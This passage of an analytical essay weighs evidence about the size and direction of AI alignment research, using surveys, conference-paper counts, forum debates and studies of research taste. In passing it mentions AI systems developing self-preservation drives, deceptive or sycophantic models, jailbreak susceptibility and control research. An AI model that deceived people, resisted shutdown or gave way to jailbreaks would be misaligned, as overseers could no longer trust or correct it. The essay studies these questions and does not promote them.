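Researchers who don't know a term may still know the idea, and in a large field they often don't know each other's terms. In the same survey, 41% had never heard of Markov random fields, an established technique in machine learning, or knew only the name. Although most respondents were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control.

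People who knew the concepts better were somewhat less sceptical. Of those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI system that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others. But the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and believing that catastrophic risks are overstated was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. Much of this link could come from the safety researchers in the sample, who tend both to know the terms and to be worried. People who are already worried may also read more about the subject.

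Field tested the effect of information more directly. Participants read a short passage, for most of them a warning about AI or other new technology, and then rated the same statements again. Their views hardly changed, and the small shifts could have been due to chance. If sceptics doubted the risks only because they had never heard the arguments, the passages might have had a larger effect, although a few minutes of reading may be too little to change anyone's mind.

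The survey had a response rate of about 10%, and people interested in safety may have been more willing to reply. It also took place long after alignment had become a familiar topic, so it can't show what experts knew in 2012. It does suggest that even in 2025, many AI researchers who doubted the risks had not studied them closely.

### Stigma, and the usefulness of alignment

Karnofsky had heard that researchers were afraid of appearing unserious. David Krueger, who entered machine learning during the deep learning boom that began in 2012 and later became a professor, gave a similar account in 2026. He recalled that colleagues at first openly mocked concerns about human extinction, and that by about 2016 they had become polite but strangely uninterested. When he told strangers at conferences that he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone, they would call that cool and describe their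 own work on something else. He felt as if they thought he belonged to a cult.

Students who wanted to work on alignment told him that their professors considered it a waste of time. Students had told him the same about deep learning in its early days. Even in the 2020s, researchers worried about extinction would hint at their concern to see how others reacted before stating it openly.

Krueger also remembers that deep learning researchers around him dismissed Stuart Russell as a representative of old-fashioned AI when Russell began to speak publicly about the risks in 2013. This shows a difficulty with counting endorsements, because people who reject a view can always decide that its supporters have the wrong kind of expertise.

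Stigma explains away a lack of researchers only if it has nothing to do with the idea's merits. Karnofsky had the impression that AI researchers lacked concrete reasons for their attitude, which suggests that this stigma was unrelated to the merits. However, both men became advocates for work on AI risk, and a sceptical professor might remember the same conversations as sensible advice to students.

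Krueger had expected alignment to attract scientists out of curiosity, because it raises new and fundamental questions, but by his account very few came for that reason. Interest surged from 2020 because alignment methods turned out to be useful for large language models. A model such as OpenAI's GPT-3 could do far more than it did by default, but getting it to do what a user wanted took specialised skill, so methods that solved this problem were worth a lot of money. Many researchers then accepted that alignment was a real technical problem but still denied that it had anything to do with extinction. Krueger did not notice many of them beginning to worry about extinction until 2021 and 2022.

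### What the field's later growth shows

Alignment has since become a much larger research area, which is strong evidence against the prediction Karnofsky made from the experts' silence. If AI researchers had held decisive objections all along, we would expect them to have raised those objections when the subject became popular, and far fewer of them to have taken it up.

The growth is much weaker evidence that the early warnings about extinction were right. Companies want chatbots that follow instructions whether or not AI could threaten humanity. Suppose that, because of this demand, the field had a 90% chance of growing if the risk is serious and an 85% chance if it isn't. Its growth would raise someone's belief that the risk is serious from 10% to only 10.5%. The concern about extinction that Krueger noticed in 2021 and 2022 is stronger evidence, because demand for better chatbots doesn't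 explain it, but some researchers may have adopted it from one another.

The growth also does not show that the institute's own agenda was a good one. The institute wanted to work out a theory of Friendly AI in advance. As Krueger describes it, the research that spread started from existing systems and tried to solve their problems, while many of the fundamental questions remain unsolved.

Karnofsky's criticisms therefore need separate verdicts.

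| Criticism in 2012 | Did it rest on the experts' absence? | How it looks now |
|---|---|---|
| Experts probably have strong objections | Yes | Wrong, as Karnofsky himself concluded |
| Advanced AI could and should work as a tool | No | Chatbots that only answer questions fit it, but leading models now also work as agents |
| Theory written in advance will probably be irrelevant | No | Partly supported, since most of the growth came from work on language models |
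| An untested Friendly AI would be extremely dangerous | No | Still open, since nobody has built one |
| The institute argues vaguely and is badly run | No | Largely correct, as Muehlhauser agreed at the time |

Karnofsky's wish for ways to test and correct ideas has also held up fairly well. Researchers who align language models can try a method, see how the model behaves and adjust the method, which nobody could do with a theory of machines that did not yet exist. Krueger thinks such methods have done little to make AI trustworthy, so a method that makes today's models more useful may still fail with more capable ones.

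## How large alignment research is now, and how its own small agendas are judged

Alignment was still a tiny part of machine learning in 2019, four years after Karnofsky stopped treating the experts' absence as a sign of hidden objections. That year the three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, accepted 2,701 papers, and only nine (0.3%) were about AI safety, which includes alignment. By 2026 safety's share had grown to 8.3%.

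These figures come from a 2026 project that classified all 55,794 papers the conferences had accepted since 2019. A language model assigned each paper, based on its title and abstract, to one of four classes: AI safety, truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. It classified 2,328 papers, or 4.2% of the total, as AI safety.

| Year | Safety's share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
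|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

A classifier's false alarms matter most when safety papers are rare. If the model had mislabeled 1% of other papers as safety, it would have counted about 27 safety papers in 2019 even if there were none. It counted nine, so such errors were uncommon that year, and a steady rate of them can't explain the rise to 8.3%. The unclear boundary between classes is a bigger problem, since work on why models make things up, for example, could count as safety or as truthfulness. Researchers may also start to describe the same work as safety once safety becomes popular, much as some grant applicants began to mention Alzheimer's when money for it grew.

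Most of the growth came from outside the original safety community. The project searched the full text of the safety papers for links to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. It found links for five of the nine papers in 2019, but for only 150 of the 954 papers it could retrieve for 2026. The search missed some links, though probably not enough to change this result. Many machine learning researchers have therefore taken up safety without belonging to the groups that first promoted it. Premise 3 of the argument from small share would predict this for an important agenda.

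The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, reported a smaller share. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counted about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, or about 2% of all AI research, but its data stop just before the steepest growth. That share is about twice the share among the conference papers for similar years, 2019 to 2023, when 215 of 22,661 papers (0.9%) were on safety.

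Part of that difference must come from the definition. ETO trained a model to find anything related to AI safety, including security and similar concerns, whereas the conference project put some related topics in separate classes. The venues also differ. If 45,000 articles are 2% of AI research, the total is over two million, about a hundred times as many papers as the three conferences accepted in those years. ETO also left out research without an English title and abstract. Separating the effect of the definition from that of the venues would require applying a single definition to both collections.

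ETO found that AI safety articles averaged 28 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles overall. Safety therefore received about 3.5% of the citations with 2% of the articles, although a few highly cited papers can raise an average a lot.

### The shares inside safety

The conference project also put each safety paper into one of 17 areas, six of which appear below.

| Area | What it studies | Papers | Share of safety papers |
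|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | What happens inside an AI system when it produces an answer | 657 | 28% |
| Alignment training | Ways to train a model to behave as intended | 457 | 20% |
| Scalable oversight | How people can supervise systems more capable than themselves | 164 | 7% |
| Agent foundations | The mathematics of goal-directed agents, such as how an agent could reason about a world that contains it | 27 | 1.2% |
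| Control | How to prevent harm from a system even if it has bad aims | 9 | 0.4% |
| AI welfare | Whether AI systems have interests that matter morally, and how to treat them if so | 2 | 0.1% |

By this count, interpretability is 24 times as large as agent foundations. But much safety research appears only in workshops, preprints, company reports and blog posts. Machine learning conferences mostly publish experiments on working systems, so theorems about idealised agents and moral arguments about machines are unlikely to appear there. An agenda could have a hundred active researchers and almost no papers at these conferences.

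Control is probably an example of this. It has only nine papers in the count, yet people who describe the safety community often list it among the main kinds of work. The count also hides some work by giving each paper only one label, so a paper that uses interpretability to catch a deceptive model can count towards only one area. A tiny share of conference papers is therefore weak evidence even about how many people work on AI welfare or agent foundations.

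### Who counts as working on superintelligence

Chi Nguyen and peterbarnett (2026) wrote in *PSA*, a June post on the forum LessWrong, that almost nobody was working on alignment, by which they meant making superintelligent AI share human values or follow human instructions. As exceptions, they listed the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which pursues a theoretical approach devised by Paul Christiano; parts of Google DeepMind; some scattered people at universities or on their own; and probably a new organisation called Sequent. They wrote that most of the safety community did less direct work, such as capability testing, risk assessment, control and policy.

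Nguyen and peterbarnett took no position on whether this was a mistake, and neither of them worked on alignment. They wrote the post quickly, after talking to someone who assumed a large part of the community worked on the problem. They later called the original title unnecessarily provocative and changed it to say almost nobody was working on the problem directly.

One commenter on *PSA* estimated that "probably a few hundred people" were doing direct alignment work, counting research on supervising AI systems, on how a model's training carries over to new situations, on interpretability, and on tests that try to provoke bad behaviour. If the safety community had 2,000 members, 30 people doing direct alignment work would be 1.5% of it and 300 would be 15%. Much of that tenfold difference would come from how direct alignment work is defined, even if everyone agreed on what each person does.

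Other commenters couldn't tell what the post counted as alignment research. Its list included some work on debate, a method in which AI systems argue opposing sides so that a weaker judge can find the truth. One commenter thought debate clearly would not work for systems of unlimited ability, and asked why it counted when other research on current models did not. Another asked whether "alignment" meant methods that work at any level of ability, or methods good enough for the earliest superintelligent systems, which could then help to align their successors.

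An outsider counting alignment researchers can't decide whom to include without first deciding whether work on today's models helps with superintelligence. The two sides disagree mainly about that question, so the resulting share can't be independent evidence for either of them, however careful the count.

The commenter who counted a few hundred people thinks such incremental work helps. Researchers have invested in it partly because they hope to align systems slightly more capable than humans and improve their methods as they go. The commenter finds the usual objections unpersuasive, but also thinks that machine learning researchers, policymakers and effective altruists underrate foundational work, because ordinary methods might fail if AI began to improve very quickly.

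Sceptics of incremental work reply that the easiest ways to improve a model today may work only while the model is weak. For example, companies commonly train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* argued that this works well for current models but probably won't for superhuman ones, since people can't reliably rate answers they don't understand. The same essay estimated that there were about 300 alignment researchers worldwide, against 100,000 people working to make AI more capable, and said many of the 300 were doing speculative theory.

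### Whether language models made theory obsolete

Another commenter on *PSA* explained why theory has become less prominent since then. Five years earlier, the commenter wrote, people assumed that human-level AI would require a deep understanding of intelligence, and hoped that this understanding would also show how to steer it. Developers instead made great progress through trial and error with large amounts of data and computing. Alignment researchers now work the same way, on narrow questions such as whether people can catch a misbehaving model by reading its written reasoning.

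This account is only partly right about the history. At least one person thinking about the foundations of alignment had expected something like today's models. A commenter replied with a passage this person had written ten years earlier. In it, they called it plausible that a large neural network with some simple additions could reach human level without new ideas about how intelligence works, and concluded that alignment research should focus mainly on that possibility. ARC's theoretical work is also meant for language models, so theory and work on language models are not necessarily in competition.

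The discussion then moved to older technologies. Nicolas Appert invented canning about fifty years before germ theory explained why it worked, and steam engines came about a century before thermodynamics. The other side cited general relativity, which Einstein worked out largely from theoretical principles and physicists spent the next century testing. Both sides chose their own examples, so these cases can't show how often theory has to come first.

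When an explosion in Alfred Nobel's laboratory killed five people, other engineers could learn from it. If the first badly aligned superintelligence could kill everyone, nobody would be left to try again. On this view, the success of language models shows that people can build intelligence without a theory of it, but not that they can safely align a superintelligence without one. The reply was that governments and companies cannot delay superintelligence indefinitely, so work on weaker systems may be the only realistic preparation. That reply concerns which work has better prospects and does not make the theoretical questions less important.

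### Searching under the streetlight

Some theorists have a less flattering explanation for their small numbers. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, a post from December 2024, John Wentworth retold the joke about a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is better there. He argued that most safety researchers similarly work on easy problems rather than ones that could plausibly decide whether humanity survives.

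Wentworth illustrates the cause with two invented newcomers. Alice looks for a way to make an AI system reveal what it knows, even when the sensors people rely on give a false picture. After a few months she understands why the problem is hard, sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to policy work. Bob works on debate and soon has some small results. He stays because he feels he is making progress and his funders can see it, although nobody can easily measure how much his results help humanity survive.

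This effect could be strong. Suppose 500 people start on a hard problem and 500 on an easy one, and anyone who goes a year without a result leaves. If 10% of the people on the hard problem and 80% of those on the easy one get a result each year, 50 and 400 remain after one year, and 5 and 320 after two. The hard problem's share of researchers falls from 50% to 1.5%, although nobody has concluded that it matters less.

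Wentworth acknowledges that the same thing would happen if the easy problem really were more important. Selection for visible results can therefore explain why an important problem has a small share of the field, but it isn't a reason to think the hard problem is important. He explicitly assumes that most researchers are working on the wrong things, and links to other posts for the arguments.

His second explanation is harder to test. A third newcomer, Carol, glimpses the core of Alice's problem, sees no way to begin, and instinctively turns back to something easier. Wentworth expects her to justify this afterwards, perhaps by saying that the easier version makes useful progress or that future AI systems will solve the rest, and to find another justification if someone argues her out of the first. But a person who had thought it through and reached a sound conclusion would also give these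 reasons. Seeing what researchers choose when they have secure funding and don't need quick results would be more informative.

Wentworth mostly blames recruitment through student clubs, and thinks progress on the core problems takes roughly the skills of a postdoctoral physicist. He also suggests that companies favour whichever theory of alignment is easiest to reconcile with racing to build AI.

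An organiser of ILIAD, a theory conference that Wentworth had praised, called Wentworth's dismissal of mainstream work unfair and uninformed. The organiser considers mathematical work on alignment neglected and possibly crucial, but can imagine many futures in which it comes too late and ordinary methods succeed. Another researcher, who also disagrees with much of the mainstream approach, argued that it became mainstream because it gets results from real systems. He thought people who prefer theory should show that they can do better, since turning an idea into an experiment is one of the main ways to find out whether they are fooling themselves.

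This is good advice to theorists, but it is also the argument from poor results. That argument is weakest for problems about systems that don't exist yet, where Wentworth's complaint is strongest, because researchers will have few experiments to show whether such problems are important.

In a third reply, the writer separated the value of one more researcher from the value of the whole agenda. The writer accepted that mainstream research is useful but thought another person would now add much more to foundational work, because far fewer people do it. The writer also expected humanity's prospects to be poor without progress on foundational work.

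### Dropped, or passed over

Premise 2 assumes that researchers would notice an important agenda, but people replying to Wentworth disagreed about whether they have. One critic of the mainstream said that tens or hundreds of newcomers had heard about problems that would defeat any alignment plan that didn't address them, and had ignored those problems anyway. The ILIAD organiser replied that people in the criticised areas understand such problems very well. A survey could help settle this if interpretability researchers described the problems in their own words and explained why their work avoids them or would succeed despite them.

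Cold fusion failed tests, but nobody in either dispute pointed to a test that agent foundations had failed. The agenda's share seems to be small partly because some people never tried it and partly because others, like Alice, tried it briefly and saw no way forward.

Even many people like Alice would provide little evidence against the agenda. A hundred people who each try for three months put in 25 years of work altogether. Under the assumptions of the earlier calculation about poor results, a promising agenda would still have a 90% chance of no success after that much work, so the likelihood ratio against it is only about 1.1. The ratio may be even lower, because each newcomer repeats the same first steps.

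More persistent theorists provide better evidence. If a hundred of them had worked for ten years without finding a usable method, the ratio would be 2, which would lower the probability that the theory is promising from 50% to 33%. This gives some reason to doubt that the theory will succeed, but it is very little evidence about how much depends on its questions. The incremental agendas haven't passed the decisive test either, since nobody has used their methods to align a superintelligence.

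### Asking experts to judge the proposals

If shares are such weak evidence, perhaps experts should read the proposals and say which are better. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how well safety researchers agree when they do this, and whether AI models can predict their judgements.

Baig and colleagues had the model Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 research proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers judged each question's proposals separately, then discussed them in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair.

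Before discussion, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Discussion didn't raise overall agreement, which was 49% afterwards. But agreement was 68% in the 65 of 353 comparisons where a researcher still reported strong confidence after discussion. Baig and colleagues then kept only confident preferences where the scores differed by at least two points, and limited how often each proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, with an estimated agreement of 77%.

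Agreement is different from being right. If one proposal in each pair really is better, and two judges independently pick it with probability q, then

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

Agreement of 53% would mean that each judge is right 62% of the time, which gives a single judgement a likelihood ratio of 1.6. Agreement of 68% would mean that each is right 80% of the time, for a ratio of 4. For comparison, a small share of funding had a ratio of about 3 in the American disease figures, where the burden was unusually easy to see. Confident experts who have discussed a proposal may therefore do somewhat better than a headcount, but a quick opinion from one of them probably adds little.

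Even these figures could be too generous, because a shared prejudice makes judges agree more often without making them right more often. All the proposals in *TASTE* were for empirical research, and some of the judges came from MATS, a training programme that Wentworth names as a typical first step for Alice and Bob. If Wentworth is right about such researchers, they might agree with one another because they all favour easy problems over important ones. The study doesn't test whether experts can compare an interpretability project with one in agent foundations.

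AI models did worse than the researchers. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the preferred answer in 60% of the 92 pairs, while guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%. Swapping the order of two proposals shifted some models' estimates by up to 25 percentage points. With only 92 pairs, the test can't reliably rank the models. A reader of *TASTE* doubted that either the researchers or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

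Models might do better if someone else had already chosen the problem. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, tested such a task by giving six models recent papers to build on. The models proposed and ranked 415 experiments, and a separate program attempted all of them. The models' top-ranked experiments matched the most valued experiment more often than random picks would, but Kanke could not show that they were better choices than whichever experiment the model had written first.

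Another study, *IdeaTaste* (2026), gives some support to the argument from small share. Six language models wrote more than 90,000 proposals from a 2025 snapshot of the literature, and the study compared them with what researchers published in 2026. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI gave the lowest ratings to those whose ideas no human paper shared. Ideas that nobody pursued therefore tended to look weak rather than like missed opportunities. But the experts may share their fields' blind spots, and ideas that a model produces in bulk are probably worse on average than an agenda that several people have worked on for years.

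### Research without researchers

AI agents now do some alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents invent training methods and data to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception, telling users what they want to hear, and giving in to prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The agents' best methods significantly reduced the failures they targeted.

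Public benchmarks already measured all of these failures, so the agents could try a method, check the score and try again. Chen and colleagues note that it is hard to measure whether automation speeds up overall progress towards aligned AI. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) similarly argues that agents can take over "number-go-up" tasks, whose results anyone can check, but people still have to decide which numbers matter. It is hard to score, for instance, whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models.

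Headcount was already a rough measure of effort, and AI agents make it less accurate. Two agendas might have twenty researchers each. One has good benchmarks, and each of its researchers runs agents that do the work of nine more people. The other has no benchmark and gets little help from agents. Each has half of the researchers, but the second does only about 9% of the work. Its share of papers might fall just as far, because agents' results can be published too.

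Counting spending on computing as well as salaries would measure the real effort more accurately. It would also favour agendas with measurable goals, as Bob's funders do, so an outsider who saw the second agenda's 9% share would mainly learn that nobody had found a way to score its results.
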